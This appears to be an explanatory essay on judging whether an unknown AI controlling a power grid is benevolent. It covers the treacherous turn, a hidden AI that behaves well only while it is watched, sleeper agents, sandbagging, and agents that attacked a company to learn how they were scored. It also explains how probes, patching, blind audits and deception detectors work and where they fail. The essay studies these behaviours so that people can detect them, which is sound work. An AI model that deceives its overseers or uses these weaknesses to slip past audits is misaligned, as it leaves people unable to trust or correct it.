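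The probability that the careless program behaves well in 100 independent trials is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The other two are certain to. Bayes' theorem therefore gives the careless program a probability of

$$\frac{0.0059}{1+1+0.0059}\approx 0.3\%$$

| Good trials so far | Benevolent | Hostile and patient | Hostile and careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 23.0% |
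| 50 | 48.1% | 48.1% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.3% |

The probability that the program is hostile has fallen from 67% to 50%, and the engineers can be almost certain that it will behave well in the next trial. But the probability that it is hostile *and patient* has risen by the same amount as the probability that it is benevolent, and the two would still be equal after another thousand good trials.

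If the engineers had started with a 90% probability of benevolence, 1% for the patient type and 9% for the careless type, 100 good trials would have raised the probability of benevolence to almost 99%. The odds between the benevolent and patient types would still be 90 to 1, because both behave well in trials.

A spotless record could even count against benevolence. If a benevolent program makes an innocent mistake that looks like misbehaviour in 1% of trials, it has about a 37% chance of a clean record after 100 trials. The patient program, if it never slips, is certain to have a clean record, which makes that record about 2.7 times as likely from the patient program as from the benevolent one.

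### When patience stops paying

A hostile program that waited forever would do no more damage than a benevolent one, so it matters when it would stop waiting. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party can earn trust only through actions, such as giving accurate information or doing useful work, and may eventually gain more by betraying that trust than by keeping it.

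Suppose a hostile program values its first year of operation at 1 and each later year at 90% of the year before. Running indefinitely is then worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ to it. If the engineers would switch it off after its first attack, it should attack only when it would gain more than 10 by doing so.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked a similar question about governments. In the Second World War, for example, British intelligence used double agents to mislead Germany about where the D-Day landings would be. Each such deception risks exposing the agents, so a government has a reason to save them for something important. But it can also wait too long, which Axelrod illustrates with a dice game. On average, a player who accepts any roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or higher wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. The best policy in his model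 is to act as soon as the stakes reach a set threshold.

Axelrod points out that leaders may therefore be overconfident about what their opponents will do just when the stakes become high. The engineers could make the same mistake if they used a hundred mild weeks to predict what the program will do in a crisis that makes the whole region depend on it.

Axelrod proposes that treaties divide something like a troop withdrawal into stages of roughly equal importance, so that neither side ever gains much by a sudden betrayal. The engineers could likewise limit the program's access so that no single attack would be worth more than 10 to it. Even a hostile program would then have a reason to keep behaving well, so the engineers wouldn't need to know which type it was.

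The engineers can also use the threshold to learn which type the program is. Suppose the program has passed up five good opportunities to black out the region, and a patient hostile program would have had a 40% chance of taking each one. The chance that a patient hostile program would pass up all five is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. If the engineers initially considered the patient and benevolent types equally likely, the probability that the program is the patient type is now about 7%.

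But the engineers have to guess the threshold, and a program waiting for something bigger would have passed up all five opportunities. They also can't responsibly give it a real opportunity to black out the region, and its response to a fake one is good evidence only if it can't tell that the opportunity is fake.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The best-known argument about a patient hostile AI is Bostrom's. He imagines that people spend decades automating cars, factories and weapons. The smarter systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it carefully in a sealed environment. It behaves better as they make it smarter, so they let it out, and it turns on them.

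Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, calls this a *treacherous turn*. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. An AI could have goals that conflict with people's.
2. While it is weak, people can switch it off or change its goals, and it gets more from cooperating with them than from fighting them.
3. If it is smart enough, it will realise this.
4. So while it is weak, it will cooperate, whatever its goals are.
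5. If it becomes strong enough, people can no longer stop it, and it can get more by pursuing its own goals directly.
6. So an AI with conflicting goals may cooperate until it is strong and then stop, without warning.

If the argument is right, a weak AI is about equally likely to behave well whether or not its goals conflict with ours (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The encouraging data in Bostrom's story all come from systems too weak for step 5 to apply. He argues that greater intelligence makes a dumb system safer but a smart one more dangerous.

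The first step claims only that conflicting goals are possible. The orthogonality thesis supports that, but it doesn't say how common they are.

Steps 2 and 5 rely on the idea of a threshold. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes two. An AI passes the first when it can take what it wants by force, and the second when it can resist people who try to shut it down or change its goals. It may pass them at different times. For example, the grid program's copy in a second control room might make it very hard to remove long before it could take over anything. An AI that had passed only one threshold might start to resist people openly, which would give them some warning.

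Step 4 is less certain than it looks, because waiting makes sense only for an AI that expects to become strong. One that expects the engineers to replace it next month has little to gain from a good reputation and might as well act now. Bostrom's partial answer is that such an AI might not mind being replaced if it expected its successor to have similar goals.

He also describes a turn that involves no pretence at first. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years, the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal never changed, and a search for signs of deception before then would have found nothing because the AI had nothing to hide.

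### Danaher's objection

Bostrom objects to relying on repeated tests in a realistic simulation before an AI is released, because the AI might behave well in order to get out. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares this objection with the sceptical theists' defence of belief in God. Critics of that belief argue that some suffering seems pointless and therefore probably is. Sceptical theists reply that God sees further than we do, so the fact that suffering seems pointless to us is no evidence that it is. Bostrom similarly appeals to a mind that plans further ahead than ours, but he uses it to reject the inference from apparent goodness to real goodness.

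Critics of sceptical theism say it would leave us unable to make even obvious moral decisions. If you found a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death, and really couldn't tell whether such suffering serves some greater good, you also couldn't tell whether you should call an ambulance. Nobody thinks you should hesitate, so the critics conclude that something is wrong with the theory.

Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may cause a similar problem, though only for our beliefs about AI. Elsewhere in his book, Bostrom suggests that an AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm. If so, a poor result can't reassure anyone either. Danaher asks whether Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, might already have been dangerously intelligent and biding its time.

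Danaher draws two opposite arguments from this. One is a *reductio*, which rejects an idea because it leads to absurd beliefs. Engineers routinely and successfully predict a machine's behavior from its past behavior, and giving that up seems absurd. He also compares the treacherous turn with Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume may be right about the logic, but people sensibly ignore his argument when making everyday plans.

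The other argument is that if we accept the worrying scenarios, Bostrom isn't worried enough. If an AI could already be deceiving us, we should stop all AI research and hope that none has yet passed the threshold. Danaher adds that we may have even more reason to be sceptical about an AI than about God. If God made everything, everything we see is some evidence of what God intends, but a test in a sealed simulation shows only a small part of what an AI might do. He doesn't choose between the two arguments, but says that people in this debate need to settle how seriously to take a merely possible scenario.

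The reductio is unconvincing because good behaviour does count as evidence in the three-type example. It almost eliminated the careless program and raised the probability of benevolence from 33% to 50%, though it couldn't raise it further. Suspicion of the system also differs from Hume's doubt, which applies to every regularity, whether or not there is a reason to expect a change. People can suspect that a driver who slows down for every speed camera speeds elsewhere without doubting that the sun will rise, because the driver, unlike the sun, has a motive to behave differently when unobserved.

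### What a patient program must be able to do

A better reply to both of Danaher's arguments is that a patient hostile program needs three abilities. It needs the foresight to give up gains now for larger ones later. It has to know that people are watching and will react to what they see. And it has to behave consistently, since a single lapse could give it away. Nobody had good reason to think that a quiz-playing program in 2015 had all three, so people could take the treacherous turn seriously without having to suspect Watson.

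Suppose the engineers start with a probability of 1/3 that the grid program is benevolent and 2/3 that it is hostile. They give a hostile program a 20% chance of having each of the three abilities, given that it has the ones before. Its chance of having all three is then 0.8%. A hostile program without all three is careless and misbehaves in 5% of trials, as before. After 100 good trials, the probability that the program is benevolent is about 97%. If the engineers had put the chance of each ability at 90%, the same trials would have raised that probability to only about 41%, and a patient hostile program would be more likely than a benevolent one.

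So these abilities matter, and the engineers can test for them. They can test foresight by checking how far ahead the program plans. If it cools a transformer on Sunday to prepare for Monday, but never prepares for anything more than a week away, it probably isn't waiting for next winter. They can also compare how it behaves when it could have known they were recording with how it behaves when it could not. Pfungst did something similar with Clever Hans by changing what the horse could see. If the program behaves worse when it can't know, that is strong evidence against benevolence.

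Consistency is easier to test, because the engineers only have to keep watching. If a hostile program imitated good behavior but slipped on average once in 1,000 trials, it would have a 90% chance of a clean record after 100 trials, but less than a 1% chance after 5,000. With a long record, engineers can therefore tell a benevolent program from a hostile one that occasionally slips, but not from one that never does.

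A program might be able to hide these abilities too, but only once it has foresight and knowledge of the observer. Danaher notes that Bostrom allows for a brief moment before an AI first realises that it needs to deceive anyone. People who test a system throughout its training have some chance of catching that moment, but the engineers have probably missed it, because they found the grid program already running. They can still learn from the abilities that its ordinary work requires. For instance, the program can't appear unable to plan ahead while it prepares transformers for Monday's heat.

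Studies in 2025 and 2026 found that advanced language models can often tell when someone is testing them, and that some behave differently when they think so. These findings make one of the three abilities more plausible in a recent system, but they don't establish the other two. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew that software was scoring them, but instead of waiting patiently, they attacked another company to find out how the software worked.

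A capable benevolent program would also have all three abilities, so finding them would not show that the program is hostile. Their absence would not rule out a program like the AI in Bostrom's happy sponsor example, which behaves well only until it discovers a better method of reaching its goal. The engineers could test for this problem by giving the program new ways of reaching its goal in a simulation and observing what it does.

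If the program has all three abilities, the engineers need evidence it has no control over. Spence calls anything that applicants display but can change a *signal*, and anything they can't change, such as their age, an *index*. Everything the grid program does while it knows that people are watching is a signal. The engineers would be most likely to find an index inside the program, if they could learn to read its internal workings.

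## What examining the internals adds

Suppose the engineers copy the grid program onto their own machine. It still sends no messages, but they can stop it at any moment and read everything in its memory. This could settle questions that watching its behavior never could. A competent program whose objective is to keep homes lit makes the same choice in every storm as a self-defeating one whose objective is to keep them dark. If somebody wrote the program as a search routine plus an objective, the engineers can tell which it is by checking whether the routine picks the highest or lowest score, and whether lit homes raise or lower that score.

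If the program is instead a trained neural network, each input sets off a long calculation whose intermediate results, called *activations*, are thousands of numbers. The engineers can read all of these numbers without knowing what any of them stands for.

### How a probe works

One way to make sense of activations is to train a *probe*. The engineers choose a property that they can check for themselves, such as whether an operator is logged in. They record the program's activations at 2,000 moments and note whether anyone was logged in at each. They then train a simple classifier on half of the moments to predict the login from the activations alone, and test it on the other half. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of such methods, describe the simplest kind of probe, which is linear:

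$$\text{prediction}=g(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each a weight, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ turns the resulting score into a prediction. Training the probe changes only $w$ and $b$, not the program.

Suppose there are two activations, and training gives $w=(3,-1)$ and $b=-1$. When the activations are 0.8 and 0.4, the score is $2.4-0.4-1=1$, which is above zero, so the probe predicts that someone is logged in. When they are 0.2 and 0.5, the score is −0.9, so it predicts that nobody is.

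If the probe is right at 95% of the new moments, the activations probably contain information about logins. But a powerful enough classifier can find a pattern in almost anything, so researchers also train the same kind of probe on random labels. If this second probe scores 60%, the 35-point gap is good evidence that the information is there. If it scores 93%, the first probe's score mostly reflects its ability to fit any labels, and is weak evidence about the program. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the simplest probe that works. They also warn that a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, since a different probe might find it.

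Even a successful probe doesn't show that the program *uses* the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a system's representations of sentences can encode linguistic properties that its task doesn't require. Similarly, the grid program might load a whole status file to get one voltage reading, and the file might also list who is logged in. A probe would then detect logins even if they made no difference to the switching.

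That difference matters here because a hostile program that behaves well only while people are watching has to both detect when they are watching and act on it.

### Testing whether the program uses what it has

To find out whether the program acts on the information, the engineers can remove it and see what changes. In a method called *amnesic probing*, they subtract the part of the activations that the probe reads:

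$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

With activations of 0.8 and 0.4, $h\cdot w$ is 2 and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 10, so the engineers subtract 0.2 times $(3,-1)$, which leaves 0.2 and 0.6. The probe now gives the same score whether or not anyone is logged in. They then run the altered copy in a simulator. If it starts cutting off the suburbs while operators are logged in, the original was probably behaving better because it detected them.

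If the subtraction changes nothing, the program may still use the information, because there may be a second copy elsewhere in its activations. If the switching does change, the subtraction may have damaged something else. A second method, *activation patching*, helps with this. The engineers take the relevant part of the activations from a moment when someone was logged in and insert it at a moment when nobody was. If the program then behaves as though someone were logged in, that part is enough to produce the change.

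### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a small maze written as text and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They knew the model's goal, a big advantage over the engineers, but judged how it pursued that goal from its moves and activations.

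In the first test, the model moved along a shortest path about 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring a direction such as up or left.

In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who had not seen its instructions might reasonably have concluded that it had a second goal, collecting keys.

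The researchers then used probes to predict, from the model's activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square was a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position. They combined the predictions for every square into a map of the maze as the model seemed to represent it. A small neural network probe got about 70% of squares right, and up to 76% in mazes of 11 by 11 squares, where a linear probe got 39%. The predicted positions of the model and the goal were usually slightly off, by fewer than two squares on average.

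When the model goes the wrong way, it may not be trying very hard, or it may be mistaken about where things are. Its moves alone can't show which, but the decoded maps can help. The researchers worked out the best moves on each map and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were best moves on the map. Many of the model's errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the maze, and they are weaker evidence against its having the goal than they seemed.

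I would want a baseline before relying on that figure. In an open maze with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are equally good, so a move would often count as correct by luck even on a useless map. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves slightly worse overall than the real maze did, at 82.5% against about 87%. The researchers attributed this to reducing each blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps did better than the real maze, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

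Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. After the model had reasoned about the maze, the probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activations contained something of a plan, though the probe could recover only a little of it. This is far from enough to tell the engineers whether the grid program has plans for next winter.

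The researchers also tested whether the model used its map, by patching in activations from a maze in which they had moved the model or the goal. Patching a single layer where the probes had read the map did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. We therefore know that a map of the maze can be read where the probes found it, but not that the model uses what is there to choose its moves.

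### Blind audits

Arghal and colleagues knew what they were looking for, whereas in a blind audit one group trains a model to have a secret behaviour or objective and another group tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit with human teams, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system to get a high score, and trained the model to conceal it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four teams found the objective.

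*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes a blind audit in which teams found a hidden objective with the help of *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into components that people can often label. These were one of several techniques, so they may not fully explain the teams' success. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that relies on language, in which auditors make the model write the *user's* next message, because it may reveal there what it has learned to hide in its own replies. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped.

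Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI auditor so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The auditor succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

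| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another AI wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor. Without that help, the same three tools were no better than chat. But tools that read or changed the activations helped with some of the models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, raising the average success rate from 40% to 47%. With the models trained most strongly not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse using these tools than it did with chat alone.

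One reason is that the auditor often failed to understand what the tools showed. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder found components related to the format of competitive programming problems, a very good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The three best tools all require the model to write something, so they would be no use on the grid program. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence on language in models with planted biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often auditors without access to its internals discovered it (correlation 0.79).

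### Audits of models that don't explain themselves

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closer to the engineers' situation. They trained 720 small language models to use a hidden rule to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and eight other facts. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict its other answers. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

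| What the auditor had | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also what the model wrote after "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relying on a model's own explanation worked best when that explanation was truthful. When the model said nothing, only methods that estimate how much each fact contributed to the answer were reliably useful. Relevance patching, the best of these, added about five percentage points. The other tools mostly detected *which* fact they were applied to, and hardly anything about whether it mattered to the decision (Zhong et al.).

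Knowing what kind of rule to expect also helped, though less than half as much as relevance patching. A simple program given only the same ten answers and the fact that the rule was a short decision tree scored 77.1% for models without explanations. The engineers don't know what kind of rule to expect from the grid program.

They could, however, ask its copy far more than ten questions. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, audited models that produce no language. Each model took 25 facts about a stroke patient and returned a prediction of death or disability. Liu and Yang trained eight models of four kinds and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor that lowered the predicted risk. They then had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, invent patients, enter their data into the models and study the predictions.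 GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

Seeing the weights, the fixed numbers that a network learns in training, barely helped the auditor describe two neural networks without planted flaws. In Liu and Yang's test, its description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it had both the weights and queries, compared with 94.7% from queries alone.

The auditor also raised many doubtful alarms. Of its 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, so the AI auditor's advantage was that nobody had to tell it what to look for.

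Encouragingly for the engineers, querying a copy works even if the model can't talk. They could give the copy thousands of invented storms and learn in a week what might take decades to see on the real grid. But this would teach them only its policy, and even complete knowledge of the policy would not settle what its values are. Queries are also sometimes insufficient. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an audit in which auditors without access to the internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

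All of these audits used planted secrets. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the way researchers train a model strongly affects how easily tools can read a planted behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would also help with naturally arising ones. This matters for the grid program because any hidden aim it has may have arisen without anyone planting it.

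### How would anyone test a deception detector?

The engineers would most like a probe that detects bad intentions. To train one, they need correctly labeled examples. They can check whether an operator was logged in at 3 p.m., but they can't check whether the program was trying to mislead anyone then, which is what they need the probe to detect.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers have the same problem with language models. Researchers want to detect *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect fools birds without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because she would act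 differently if she expected her opponent to call. One can test the dog by seeing whether it stops whining when its owner looks sceptical.

Many standard examples of AI deception may be more like the dog. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that behave badly only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for these models that seems to work extremely well. Its makers took the average activations when a model answered yes to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average when it answered no. The difference gave them a direction, and they measured how far new activations pointed along it. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the detector scores the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time, although its makers used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour to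 build it.

Smith and colleagues ask whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone or has just acquired a reflex. If 90 of the 100 "deceptive" examples in a test are really reflexes, a detector that recognises every reflex but misses every strategic lie will score 90%, even though strategic lies are what it is meant to find.

Even a plain lie can be hard to label. In one test, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and knows about an incident there. When the President asks whether there has been a breach, the model says everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story, and writing a character who lies isn't lying. In another case, the researchers told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen. It was then so hard to convince otherwise that they think its belief had changed,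 in which case it was being honest when it called itself Qwen.

The problem underlying these cases is that we often know neither an AI's beliefs nor its goals, and have to guess both from the same behaviour. By contrast, if we know what an animal wants, which is usually food, safety or a mate, we can work out what it believes from what it does.

Suppose the old transformer is at 95°C, and the grid program writes 80°C in the operators' log. The program may believe that the temperature is 80°C. It may know the true figure and want the operators to leave the transformer alone. Or it may know the true figure and be following an old rule that caps readings at 80°C to avoid false alarms. The engineers can test the first explanation because they can label the temperature with their own thermometer. If a probe reads 95°C from the activations, and patching in a lower temperature changes the switching,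 they can rule it out. To separate the other two, they need something like the test of the dog. They could let the program learn that nobody acts on the log any more, and see whether it starts recording the true temperature or keeps writing 80°C, as it would if it were following a fixed rule.

Researchers have proposed ways around the labelling problem, but Smith and colleagues think most of them help only a little. One is to label examples by reading a model's chain of thought. This misses any deception the model doesn't put into words, and the grid program doesn't write its thoughts down. Another is to train a model to hold a particular false belief, but then someone has to establish that the model really holds that belief. A third is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but argue that nobody could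 yet show that it does, so nobody would know how much weight to give an alarm.

That seems right to me, but detectors could still be useful. Experiments like the one with the log can let us label a few cases with some confidence, and a detector that matched all those labels would deserve some trust. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying systems that take real actions, because an action can contradict what a system says. The grid program is such a system, since it does little besides act.

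### Programs of unfamiliar design

Most of these tools were built for language models, and the grid program may be nothing like one.

| Method | What it needs | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending invented inputs to a copy | A copy that runs, and inputs the engineers can write | Probably, for almost any design |
| Probes for facts about the grid | Internal numbers to record, and correct labels | Often, if the program represents those facts in a consistent way |
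| Removing or patching activations | A way to change the internals while the program runs | Often, but the engineers must first find the right place |
| Estimating how much each input contributed | Usually a network in which small changes to the input have small effects on the output | To most neural networks, but not to a list of if-then rules |
| Having the model write, or steering it with example prompts | A system that handles language | No |

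The second row depends on the biggest assumption. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector can work on new cases only if some internal feature is consistently present whenever the system deceives. Their extreme example of a system without such a feature is Block's lookup machine. Its stored replies might include many lies, but where they are stored would not distinguish them from the truths.

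Their more realistic case is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play a "discovered attack", in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent would benefit from expecting this. But no part of the program has to represent discovered attacks, because the search may arrive at each one separately. Similarly, the grid program might mislead the engineers every winter without containing anything that a probe could identify as deception.

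If the program works by searching, the engineers would do better to read the search itself, which would contain the futures the program had considered and the score it gave to each. They could check whether the program had considered futures in which they switched it off, and whether those futures changed its choice.

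## Unexamined premises in arguments about an unknown AI

Suppose a journalist hears about the grid program and asks the engineers, "Is the unknown AI benevolent or malevolent?" They could reach for their records of storms and blackouts and start weighing the evidence. But an engineer who gives either answer accepts six assumptions along with it:

1. There is something to ask about. (The odd switching may come from worn relays and a strange summer.)
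2. It is one thing.
3. It is an AI.
4. It is an agent.
5. It has an attitude to people. (It may have data on voltages and no information about people at all.)
6. That attitude is goodwill or ill will, not indifference or a mixture.

Suppose the engineers give each of the six assumptions an 80% probability, provided that the ones before it are true. The probability that all six are true is then $0.8^6$, or about 26%. "Neither" is therefore the most probable answer to the journalist's question, even though no single assumption looks very doubtful.

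People have gone wrong even on the first assumption, that the being exists. Around 1900, the American astronomer Percival Lowell drew networks of straight lines that he saw on Mars through his telescope, and argued that Martians had dug them as canals to carry water from the poles. Since the canals crossed the whole planet, he thought their builders must be intelligent and had given up war. Spacecraft photographs later showed no canals. It may be reasonable to infer peacefulness from cooperation across a planet, but the builders Lowell described did not exist.

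### The present King of France

A *presupposition* is something that a speaker takes for granted in saying or asking something else. The standard example is "The present King of France is bald", which Bertrand Russell discussed in 1905, when France had no king. Sacramento State's *Definite Descriptions* explains that Russell analysed the sentence as three claims: there is a present King of France, there is only one, and he is bald. Because the first claim is false, Russell's analysis makes the whole sentence false.

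"The present King of France is not bald" sounds just as wrong, which is a problem because the denial of a false sentence should be true. Russell answered that the denial has two meanings. It can mean that France has exactly one king and he is not bald, which is false. Or it can mean that no one is both the only king of France and bald, which is true.

P. F. Strawson disagreed with Russell in 1950. He thought that a speaker who calls the king of France bald doesn't claim that there is a king, and implies it only in "a very special and odd sense of 'imply'" (quoted in Cohen 2008). On his view, if France has no king, the sentence is neither true nor false, and the question of whether the king is bald doesn't arise. But PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* points out that this view is less convincing for "The King of France is sitting in that chair." Most people would probably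 call that sentence false, because they can see that the chair is empty.

Some claims about an unknown AI can be shown to be false without first finding out whether the AI exists. For example, "The unknown AI opened switch 12 on the grid at midnight" is false if switch 12 stayed closed. But nobody can check "The unknown AI is benevolent" without first finding out whether there is an AI.

The disagreement between Russell and Strawson also affects how people report probabilities. Suppose two engineers both think there is a 26% chance that all six assumptions are true, and that if they are, benevolence and malevolence are equally likely. The one who follows Russell will say the probability of malevolence is 13%. The one who follows Strawson may set aside the cases in which the question doesn't arise and say it is 50%. They agree about everything on the grid, but a newspaper that printed only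 the 50% would alarm many readers.

An easy way to find a presupposition is to ask what people who answer "yes" and people who answer "no" both assume. Someone who says the AI is benevolent and someone who says it isn't usually both assume that the AI exists.

### Loaded questions, false dilemmas and begging the question

A question is *loaded* if it presupposes something that the person answering may not accept. "When did the program decide to protect the hospital?" is loaded, because an engineer who answers with a date concedes that the program decided something. Most questions presuppose something, which is harmless when everybody accepts it. "When will the storm arrive?" presupposes a storm, which forecasters can see on the radar. If the presupposition is doubtful, it is better to challenge it than to answer the question.

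A *false dilemma* leaves out at least one possibility. An engineer who rules out malevolence might conclude that the program is benevolent. That would follow if the program had to be one or the other, but it could also be indifferent. Suppose the engineers initially consider benevolence, malevolence and indifference equally likely, then learn something that rules out malevolence but is equally likely under the other two. The probability of benevolence rises from 33% to 50%, but an engineer who had forgotten about indifference would put it at 100%.

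*Begging the question* means relying on a premise that people would accept only if they already accepted the conclusion. For example, an engineer might argue that the program must have goals because it *chose* to spare the hospital. A colleague who doubts that the program has goals will also doubt that it chose anything. They can both accept that the hospital kept its power, so the argument should start there. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people attribute human qualities to AI, note that even experts beg the question this way when they describe AI systems in words that imply understanding or agency.

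### The bullying triangle

People often don't notice that they are making these assumptions, and psychologists have some evidence about why. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door.

Thirty-four students watched the film and were asked to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely as geometry, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a girl, who runs into a room to get away, and the larger man chases her.

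In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 students to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully or similar. People often cite this result, but the questions included "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" and "Why did the two triangles fight?", which presuppose that the triangle is a person and that there was a fight. A student who thought the triangles had just bumped into each other had no good way to say so. The first experiment is better evidence that people see shapes as persons without prompting, because nobody had suggested the idea to the participants.

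A third group of 44 students watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One student saw the large triangle as a prisoner escaping from his executioner. Another saw a father who hardly fights back when his wife attacks him. So reversing the film changed who was to blame in the students' stories.

The engineers may likewise feel strongly that somebody is behind the switching. Suppose real agents that moved like the shapes in the film would give people this feeling 99% of the time. The shapes gave it to 33 of 34 students, or 97%, so its likelihood ratio is only about 1.02. This is an extreme case, because the researchers designed the movements as a fight and a chase, and fewer people would see persons in leaves blowing across a yard. But the engineers don't know whether the grid program's switching is more like the film or the leaves.

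### Harm on purpose, help by accident

*Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) describes an experiment in which participants were told what a character knew and wanted, unlike the students who watched Heider and Simmel's film. Some participants read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed. Other participants read nearly the same story, except that the program would help the environment.

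Knobe put these stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he had *not* helped it intentionally. Knobe then asked another 42 people about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill without caring what happens to them. When the move put them in the enemy's line of fire, 77% said the lieutenant had done this intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he hadn't. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was harmful and 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was helpful.

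The chairman says outright in both stories that he doesn't care about the environment, so we learn little more about him from his choice. This weakens one possible defense of the difference, which is that most people care about the environment at least a little, so we learn something unusual about a man who knowingly damages it for money but not about one who knowingly improves it for money. That is a sensible way to judge a stranger's character, but the chairman has already told us his attitude.

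Knobe didn't ask whether the chairman was malevolent, and philosophers still disagree about what the answers show. Even so, people can easily go from thinking "it harmed us intentionally" to thinking "it means us harm". Suppose the grid program shuts down a substation to cool the old transformer, and a suburb loses power. A week later it reroutes power for the same reason, and a school happens to keep its lights on. Engineers who thought like Knobe's participants would record the blackout as intentional and the school's power as a lucky side effect. A manager reading their notes would conclude that the program was hostile.

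### Losing to somebody

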